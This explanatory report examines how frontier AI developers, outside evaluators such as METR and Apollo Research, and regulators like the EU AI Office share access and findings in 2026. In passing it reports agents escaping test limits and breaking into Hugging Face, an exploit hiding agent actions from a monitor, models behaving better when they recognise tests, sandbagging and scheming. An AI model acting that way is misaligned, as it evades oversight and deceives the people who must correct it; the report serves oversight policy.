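# Trust between AI evaluators, developers and regulators, and how evaluation findings reach regulation

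## Who tests frontier AI, who regulates it, and what does each need from the others?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A small number of companies train such models. A model that can repair a bank's software may also help someone break into it, so governments want to know what each new model can do and how well its maker controls it. They learn this largely from evaluations, which Brundage and colleagues define broadly as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them.

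### Developers, evaluators, institutes and regulators

A developer is a company that trains frontier models, such as Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The developer holds the model, the records of its training and the results of internal tests, and usually decides who else may look at them.

An outside evaluator tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices without being part of the developer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, does both. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR had no legal right to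 this access and could do the work only because Anthropic granted it.

Government AI institutes test models but usually cannot regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI Safety Institutes*, an early article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three functions for such bodies: evaluating systems, doing basic safety research and passing information between governments, companies and the public. It does not list enforcement. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, rates AISI as the leader among these institutes but concedes that it cannot impose decisions on companies. AISI works under voluntary agreements, so a company can launch a model without letting AISI test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic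 did this with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

A regulator has legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has held such powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, a developer "shall supply" the documents and information that the Commission requests. *Article 92* extends this to the model itself, including its source code, and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to test it. *Article 93* covers the measures that may follow, from reducing a risk to withdrawing the model from the market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026.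 According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions concerned safety, security and independent external evaluations.

Regulators can therefore compel developers, but METR and AISI cannot. They can only make requests and publish that a developer refused. An outside evaluator gains some legal force only when a regulator appoints it or when a law requires developers to hire an auditor, as Illinois law will from 2028.

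### The information problem

The developer knows the most about its model. The regulator has the authority to act but sees little of what happens inside the company. An outside evaluator could give the regulator the information it needs, but depends on the developer for the access required to obtain it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) traces the imbalance to developers holding the data, logs and model access that evaluation requires. Developers therefore have a large say over what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes regulators as seeing leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage, but unable to observe a developer's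 capabilities directly.

The difficulty is greatest for models that a company uses only internally, because they leave almost none of the evidence that public products do, such as user complaints and independent tests. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the result as circular, since oversight requires information that companies could be compelled to disclose only through oversight. For example, a proposed US federal law would let officials demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

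The body with legal authority over a model may not be the one with technical knowledge of it, as happened in the EU in spring 2026. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, whose hacking ability alarmed governments, to selected partners. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that the Commission still had no access after four or five meetings with the company. AISI, which has no regulatory power, had already tested the model. The AI Office's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so the episode does not show that they fail. Even with those powers in force, the Commission has had to learn about some events by asking. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report in November that the Commission had requested more detail from OpenAI and Anthropic on recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and where they had affected the EU.

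Developers legitimately need to keep some secrets, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers and competitors. But secrecy also leaves them unable to prove their good conduct. Brundage and colleagues argue that a credible outside audit can help a developer win government contracts, obtain insurance and defend itself in court. Government institutes can also offer knowledge of national security threats that companies lack. These benefits give developers a reason to want evaluation, but they mostly depend on favourable results, so a developer that expects a bad result has less reason to invite evaluators in.

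### Trust, trustworthiness and verification

Trusting a developer means relying on its word or conduct without checking, and accepting the risk of being wrong. A developer is trustworthy if it is competent and honest enough, on the matter in question, to deserve that reliance. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.

A regulator's trust in a developer can differ from how trustworthy the developer is. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each announce that their new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. Alder spent six weeks on the question with specialists, while Birch put twenty questions to its model in an afternoon. Alder is trustworthy on this point and Birch is not, but a health ministry cannot tell that from the announcements. It accepts Birch's statement because it knows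 the brand and likes the people, and discounts Alder's because the company is new and foreign.

This is also a problem for the market. Careful developers bear the cost of careful work, but Brundage and colleagues point out that less cautious ones can make similar claims more cheaply. They want "well-calibrated trust", which rises and falls with the evidence. If the ministry had sent someone to check how each company reached its conclusion, it would have learned within a day which statement to rely on.

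People who accept all of this still disagree about what oversight is for. Some think it should build trust, because companies that trust an overseer show it unfinished models and talk openly about faults, which can then be fixed early. Granados Hernández credits AISI's hiring from leading AI laboratories with helping to build this kind of relationship. The Commission's guidelines follow similar reasoning. Christoph notes that developers that sign its Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, receive "increased trust", while those that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

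The opposing view is that oversight should work even if the developer is not trustworthy. Uuk summarises an open letter in which The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and a group of politicians and researchers object that the most demanding duties in the EU's rules depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including those about computing power and test results. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that independent evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies, who can withdraw it when it becomes expensive.

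The disagreement depends partly on how far verification can go, which is an open technical question. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance, ranging from one at which auditors rely heavily on information from the company to one at which they could rule out significant deception by it. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a regulator has to trust somebody, and one that does not repeat a test itself must at least trust the evaluator that ran it. This supports selective checking more strongly than it supports the Commission's approach, because a developer's signature on a code is evidence of what it has promised but little evidence of what it does. A spot check is better evidence of what the developer does, provided that the developer did not choose what was checked.

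### What evaluators examine

Tests for dangerous capabilities examine what harm a model could help cause if someone tried hard to misuse it, for example to attack computer networks or design a pathogen. The tester therefore has to bring out the most that the model can do, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation can produce a false negative, where the test misses a capability the model has. Within a week of gaining access to Mythos, AISI warned in a published evaluation that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. AISI also tracks capabilities over time. It found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

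*Safeguards against misuse.* A model with a dangerous capability may still be fairly safe to sell if it reliably refuses to use it for harm. Evaluators test safeguards by looking for ways around the refusals and filters, as a determined user would. According to Granados Hernández, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and all were fixed before OpenAI released the model in 2025. Capability tests call for a different version of the model than safeguard tests, because a capability test on the public version may measure little more than how often it refuses. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request.

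*The model's own conduct.* A model can also cause harm that no user asked for, by deceiving its operators or pursuing a goal through forbidden means. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test got around limits on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved, and had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Conduct is also hard to test because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

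Some evaluations examine a developer's safety practices, such as whether it monitors its agents, secures its models and follows its own rules. Evaluators can do some of this from outside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers' published safety policies against set criteria. It gives Anthropic's policy 90 per cent for its commitments to share test results but 50 per cent on replication by third parties, because nothing in the policy requires outsiders to repeat the tests. These scores measure what a company promises. Checking whether it keeps those promises takes work like METR's three weeks at Anthropic, which tested a monitoring system by trying to defeat it.

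### From finding to use

A finding is a conclusion that an evaluator draws from tests or documents, together with its stated limits. Before it can affect regulation, an evaluator must produce it, someone must disclose it to at least the regulator, and the regulator must believe it and use it. A hypothetical case shows how each step can fail. Suppose an outside evaluator wants to know whether an unreleased model can take over a company's computer network without human help.

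In a hypothetical test, a developer gives an evaluator ten days with the version of a model it intends to sell. The model fails in all 20 attempts, mostly because it refuses. The evaluator then asks for the version without refusals and gives it better tools and longer runs, and it succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. If the developer had declined the request, the evaluator would have reported a false negative. Even 20 failures without any refusals would not have ruled out a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The test might also never have taken place. An interviewee in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reported that evaluations often run only when they help product adoption or business metrics, "or if regulation forces us".

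**Disclosed.** The evaluator's contract lets the developer redact the public report. The developer removes the details of the attack, for good reason, but also removes the number of successes, so the published sentence reads "the model showed some cyber capability in testing". Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The regulator could also receive a confidential copy, but the law may not require one with enough detail. Kwon and Casper observe that the California and New York statutes require confidential risk summaries but not the underlying evaluation data.

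A regulator that obtains a finding must still decide whether to believe it. Suppose the AI Office does obtain the figure of 6 in 20, and the developer replies that the test network had no human defenders and that the model has changed since. Both points may be true, and Kalkar and colleagues would themselves limit a finding to the version and conditions tested. Officials must then judge whether the difference matters, and they will consider the evaluator as well as the data, including whether the developer paid for the work and whether it could have refused access to a harsher critic. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a growing literature which holds that such evidence is credible only if outsiders can examine models independently of their developers. A regulator can also be too trusting and believe the zero from the first round of tests.

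The office now accepts that the model is dangerous. But its power under Article 93 to request measures against a systemic risk refers to concerns arising from an evaluation under Article 92, so the outside finding would first have to prompt an official evaluation. That evaluation takes staff, and Christoph describes the responsible unit as small. He cites a recommendation by Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. If the developer releases the model in the meantime, the office will be deciding whether to restrict a product that customers already use. If the evaluator had taken the same finding to AISI alone, the institute could have confirmed it and warned ministers, but it could not have ordered the developer to delay the release.

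## How much access does an evaluator need?

In the hypothetical network test, the evaluator found the model's hacking ability only after getting better tools, longer runs and a version of the model without refusals. Evaluators can only report what their access lets them find, so the access they need depends on the claim they are checking.

In January 2026, some months before *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* appeared, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divided access into three parts: use of the model, information about it, and time. It has no separate category for computing power or conversations with staff, though both limit what an evaluator can learn.

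### What each kind of access makes possible

Without access before release, an evaluator can test only the product that customers use. The product's refusals hide the full extent of what the model can do, and query limits may prevent the evaluator from making enough attempts for a reliable estimate. The evaluator also can't find any dangers until the public already has the model.

With black-box access, the evaluator can send queries to the model and read its answers but cannot see its inner workings. This is enough to show that a dangerous capability exists, because one working attack proves it. Failing to find a capability is poor evidence that it is absent, because evaluators can try only a tiny part of what users might type, and the result depends on their skill at elicitation. Testing a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, reduces this uncertainty by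 showing whether the model fails because it cannot do a task or because it refuses. If the evaluator can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and answers, comparing results with and without them shows how much protection they add.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who reads this reasoning trace may see that a model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or that it considered something its answer does not mention. A trace that shows neither is weaker evidence that neither happened, because written reasoning may leave out what drove the answer.

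Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and some power to alter the model. For example, the evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word or piece of a word. Suppose a model answers "yes" once in 10,000 times to a question it should always answer with "no". An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one "yes", because 1 − 0.9999ⁿ reaches 0.95 when n is about 30,000. An evaluator who can see log-probabilities can get the figure from one query. Log-probabilities reduce the number of queries less for long tasks with tools, where success depends on thousands of words and on what the tools return.

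Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data. This can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. It can also teach the model new abilities, so a fine-tuned model's results are best read as an upper limit on what the original can do.

White-box access is full access to the model. The evaluator can read and change its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and can use gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends such methods because they can help explain why a model acts as it does. They also help find backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues expect backdoors to remain very hard to find by querying, even for an evaluator who has the whole training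 dataset. Most of the evidence for white-box testing comes from models whose weights are public, and in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has since agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies how models work, analyse its models' internals.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in training. An evaluator can compare them to tell when a behaviour appeared and whether it later stopped being visible.

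Documents help an evaluator decide where to look. A description of the training data suggests what the model may have learned, and the system prompt (the product's standing instructions) may show that a model failed because it was instructed to refuse. The developer's own test results matter most for checking its public claims. The developer can share these results in full or give only an assurance about them. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but transcripts would have let METR judge that for itself.

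Staff can explain what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also wants evaluators to see employees' internal messages about their work.

Time and computing power determine how much an evaluator can do with other kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues find that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones and have to rely on existing tools. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week in 2025. Deeper model access can make up for some lost time, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Fuller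 documents can also help evaluators understand results sooner, but they are less useful when evaluators have little time to read them.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues argue that more access reduces both false negatives and false positives. An evaluator with more access can try more ways of bringing out a capability, so it is less likely to miss one. To avoid overstating a danger, it can also repeat a surprising result and learn how the product works. Without that knowledge, an evaluator might obtain an attack plan from a model and report a serious risk even though the product lacks the tools to carry out the plan.

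Experiments on open-weight models have shown that deeper access can expose behaviour that ordinary querying misses. The evidence that it reduces false positives is weaker. The paper offers a plausible mechanism but no comparable experiments, and fine-tuning could itself produce some false positives.

The paper combines the components into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below.

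| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, reasoning traces, classifiers that can be switched off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, classifier responses | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective, the classifiers themselves |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, tools, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of filters | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed test methods | Contents of datasets, the software around agents, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
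| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates or low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

AL1 is more demanding than its description as "minimal information" suggests. It includes the architecture of the developer's filters, and the evaluators who had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had much less time than it calls for. Charnock and colleagues still consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. They match the three levels to the EU code's standards for "appropriate" access but acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation.

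Security measures become stricter as access deepens. At AL1 the developer reveals little about the model's internals, but a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, so non-disclosure agreements and personnel screening already make sense. For AL2 the paper proposes controlled interfaces, secure computing environments and a division of duties, so that each person sees only what their work requires. At AL3 the evaluator would work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Anyone examining filter thresholds would be monitored and use a temporary account, with every action logged.

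### AI Assurance Levels

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives. A regulator also needs to know how much the evaluator's conclusion depends on trusting what the company says. Brundage and colleagues grade this dependence with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. AAL-2 covers risks across the company and requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-3, auditors would assume still less and examine all relevant systems and internal processes. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusion. Auditors need more evidence for higher levels, and it may include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and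 staff interviews.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. Most assessments fell short of it, relying on public information and publicly available products. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2, the highest level feasible so far, as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Deep access to a model does not guarantee high assurance about its developer. An evaluator could see every activation and gradient of the model it received without knowing whether the company uses a different one internally. To rule that out, it would need evidence from outside the model. Records of computing use could help, because a large undisclosed training run would occupy chips that the company must account for.

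### The case against testing only the final model

Apollo Research is an evaluator that specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. On 29 September 2026 it published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, which argues that tests of the final checkpoint, the version about to go on sale, could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the break-in arose much earlier in development. The paper concludes that meaningful outside testing requires embedded evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. It gives three reasons: severe failures can happen during internal use, risk depends on a company's procedures as much as on its model, and models can recognise tests. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

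Apollo Research expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before release, and perhaps never to release them. During internal use, a misaligned model might run without authorisation or corrupt the training of its successor. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent either. This is a sound reason for concern, but it supports earlier testing more directly than it supports employee-like access for evaluators. UK AISI has suggested testing at intervals, for instance when a model in training passes the previous best score on general benchmarks, and an outside evaluator could do some of that testing remotely.

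Some of the year's incidents also began in outside evaluators' test environments. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems from third-party environments. The testing company Irregular found that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed came from a single faulty scenario. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the agents escaped from OpenAI's internal test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI might have noticed that problem, but embedding evaluators with developers would not fix a faulty environment elsewhere.

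The best evidence that access to procedures matters comes from a review of OpenAI's agent monitoring in July and August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. An evaluator who could only query the final model would have learned little about this weakness, because the monitoring software is separate from the model. The researchers did not have an employee's full access, so the review is stronger evidence for giving evaluators code and documents than for giving them the same access as staff.

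*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, of 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for experimental models. These figures do not establish a trend in released products, because the higher one comes from an experiment. More tellingly, covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they introduced it. Models may therefore behave well in a test partly because they recognise it as a test.

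Apollo Research (2026) concludes that evaluators need white-box access, which could help them detect when a model knows it is being tested but doesn't say so. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, also recommends keeping models' reasoning readable and strengthening safeguards after release. Testing earlier would not be enough on its own, because a model may recognise tests at an intermediate checkpoint too. Records of internal use are more helpful because they show what the model did during real work.

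Evaluators may also need access during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) argues that scheming would escape a test of the final model only under two conditions. The model would have to avoid visible misconduct while developers could catch it, and its reasoning would have to be too obscure for evaluators to predict how it would act in other situations. At the time, Apollo had seen no such model outside controlled settings. Testing during training adds something only if the signs of scheming are easier to see then than at the end. Apollo thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain", and it accepts that scheming might leave no detectable sign at any stage.

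Developers' own repairs could make the signs disappear. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning during training and responds by adding examples of more acceptable reasoning. After enough rounds, the model may have learned to write acceptable reasoning without losing the tendency behind it. Apollo Research proposes three kinds of assessment to find out:

- Checkpoint evaluations test copies of the model from different points in training.
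- Data inspections examine the training examples, the tasks and the behaviour that training rewarded.
- Process reviews examine a log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

The last of these would expose the repeated repairs most directly, though nobody yet knows how many are too many.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. An evaluator can test the finished model for a tendency to subvert its developers, but needs the training data and rewards to check that training did not reward subversion. The evaluator needs the company's logs to check that no model attempted subversion during internal use, and needs to examine the reasoning traces and the monitors to check that the developer would have detected subversive reasoning.

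Apollo Research is therefore right that testing only the final model cannot support claims about training or internal use. For other claims, the final model is still the best one to test. A health ministry that wants to know whether customers could get help with a biological weapon needs results from the model those customers will use, with its safeguards on and off. The case for giving evaluators the same access as employees is weaker, because evaluators need particular records to check each of the four claims, and a developer could supply those without giving access to everything else.

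### The developers' case for limits

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, supports outside testing "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's work, try different methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum wants the depth of testing to reflect the risk, so a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. But the developer's own tests will often determine how far away the threshold seems, so a false negative would reduce the scrutiny that might have corrected it.

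The report also explains why deeper testing is demanding. An assessor who repeats a developer's test may need a nearly identical model, the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and substantial time and computing power. Some techniques depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the developer cannot securely share. But the Frontier Model Forum also observes that repeating tests often reveals errors in the original, while a review of methods on paper cannot catch mistakes that appear only when somebody runs the test.

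Theft of the weights is the gravest security concern, because a thief could run the model without the developer's controls. Evaluators can pose a risk even without a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which log-probabilities revealed details of a model's size and architecture, and they warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct some of its parameters or even its weights. They mainly propose letting evaluators run approved operations through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This reduces the risk, although the results can still reveal some information about the model.

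Some trade secrets are easier for a developer to protect than others. Apollo Research distinguishes diffuse information, which is valuable only in bulk, from concentrated information, which a person can pass on in a few sentences. Training data is mostly diffuse, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves them. It can also start by giving evaluators access to an old training run, or to the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. A new training method is concentrated, so technical barriers can't protect it once an evaluator understands it.

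Some proposals would avoid showing evaluators the data. A developer could run an evaluator's tests itself and return the scores. The evaluator would then have to trust that the developer used the right model and reported every result, and the developer would see the test questions and could train its next model to pass them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, treat protecting the developer's secrets and the evaluator's unpublished tests as one problem that needs a joint solution. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for safeguards that protect both sides when remote evaluations go beyond black-box testing.

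Two technical answers are secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. Secure enclaves are protected computing environments where the parties can combine their material without showing it to each other. Zero-knowledge proofs establish that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Neither is ready for routine use at this scale. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient on large computations.

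Outside evaluation also takes up the developer's staff time, since staff have to set up the safeguards, answer questions and sometimes delay a release. Standard terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the work. Apollo Research adds that assessments of training can run alongside the training, so they need not delay a release. But it doubts that useful debugging will make up for the work and delays, because developers already look for the faults that hurt their products.

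Leaks to rivals are the hardest risk to control. An evaluator who works for several developers, or later joins one, may carry knowledge between them without copying any files. CNA reports that AI companies worry about this. In the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the two outside researchers had an escort and used company devices that never left the premises, but those measures protect files better than ideas. The companies therefore have a weaker objection to deep testing of a model through a secure interface than to open conversations with staff and access to documents about training methods. Evaluators often need those conversations and documents to understand a company's procedures.

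Concentrated secrets are otherwise protected mostly by contract. OpenAI's November agreements let it withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports this of the agreement with Apollo Research. A narrower remedy would restrict what evaluators do after an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They want to protect auditors' independence, but a year's wait before joining a rival would also make much of what an evaluator had learned less valuable.

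## What terms did developers give outside evaluators in 2026?

### The summer investigation and pilot

METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but spent six there over three visits. Reuters reports that the researchers pointed out gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. On the original schedule, they would have had to draw their conclusions from incomplete data.

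OpenAI removed non-public information from METR and Redwood's report before publication. METR and Redwood also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that the report had lost nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they had eventually received. But they also disclosed that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted it.

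Their worry was reasonable, because METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's permission, and if the next company to have such an incident keeps investigators out, the public may learn very little about it. But the admission makes the report harder to interpret. Readers can't tell which sentences the evaluators softened, whereas evaluators can at least disclose that a passage is missing. The facts they established about the agents are therefore more dependable than the report's tone, which may make the incident sound milder than they thought it was.

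For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning with METR. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developer then decided what non-public information METR could include in the public report. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

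The public learned less from the pilot review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, which METR and Redwood carried out from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared in October. CNA reports that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose its redactions, although they had done so in some earlier evaluations. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

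### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Tom's Guide compares the access Anthropic had in mind to an employee's. Evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

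Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day to match the pledge and spoke of "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". It also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

Those conditions left OpenAI considerable discretion. An employee who notices something odd in a neighbouring project can usually ask a colleague or look up the documents, but an assessor whose scope was fixed in advance may have to negotiate first, and may not know there is anything to negotiate. The pledges also combined separate promises about what evaluators could see and what they could publish, and a company could keep one without keeping the other.

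Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. Reuters lists the letter's main demands as independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. The signatories also argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

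Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, is hard to reconcile with that last condition. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The signatories wanted to rule out this kind of tie, although it does not show that Faculty will be lenient with Anthropic. Anthropic has acknowledged that standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are still unsettled. It was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

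### The October dispute over publication

On 5 October, within a month of the promise of editorial freedom, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, according to two people whom Reuters did not name. Both companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

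Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

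These replies contradict less of the story than they seem to. Anthropic did not rule out that the description fitted some of its discussions, and it confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting control over whole reports, but a company can change what a report conveys by controlling only the confidential parts. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The evidence for this narrower control is therefore quite strong, but the claim about strict editorial control rests on unnamed sources.

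Some of the details that developers wanted to keep secret were the same ones that evaluators wanted to publish. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of an unusual reward used in training, and that reward is a trade secret. The evaluator can still report that the model hides mistakes without describing the reward, but other researchers then cannot judge whether the explanation is right or whether their own models have the same problem.

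The companies also discussed having employees observe embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a secret, but staff may be less candid about a problem when a colleague is listening. A ban that covered whole organisations would limit developers' access to experienced evaluators, since few organisations have METR's experience. By mid-November METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can apply only to individual evaluators.

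Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Her point applies even when a contract gives the developer no say over the evaluator's conclusions, because an evaluator that wants to be asked back has a reason to accommodate the developer. METR and Redwood had already described how that concern affected their own report.

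### Anthropic's three tiers

On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show the withheld information to evaluators, who could share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

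Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, also reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended.

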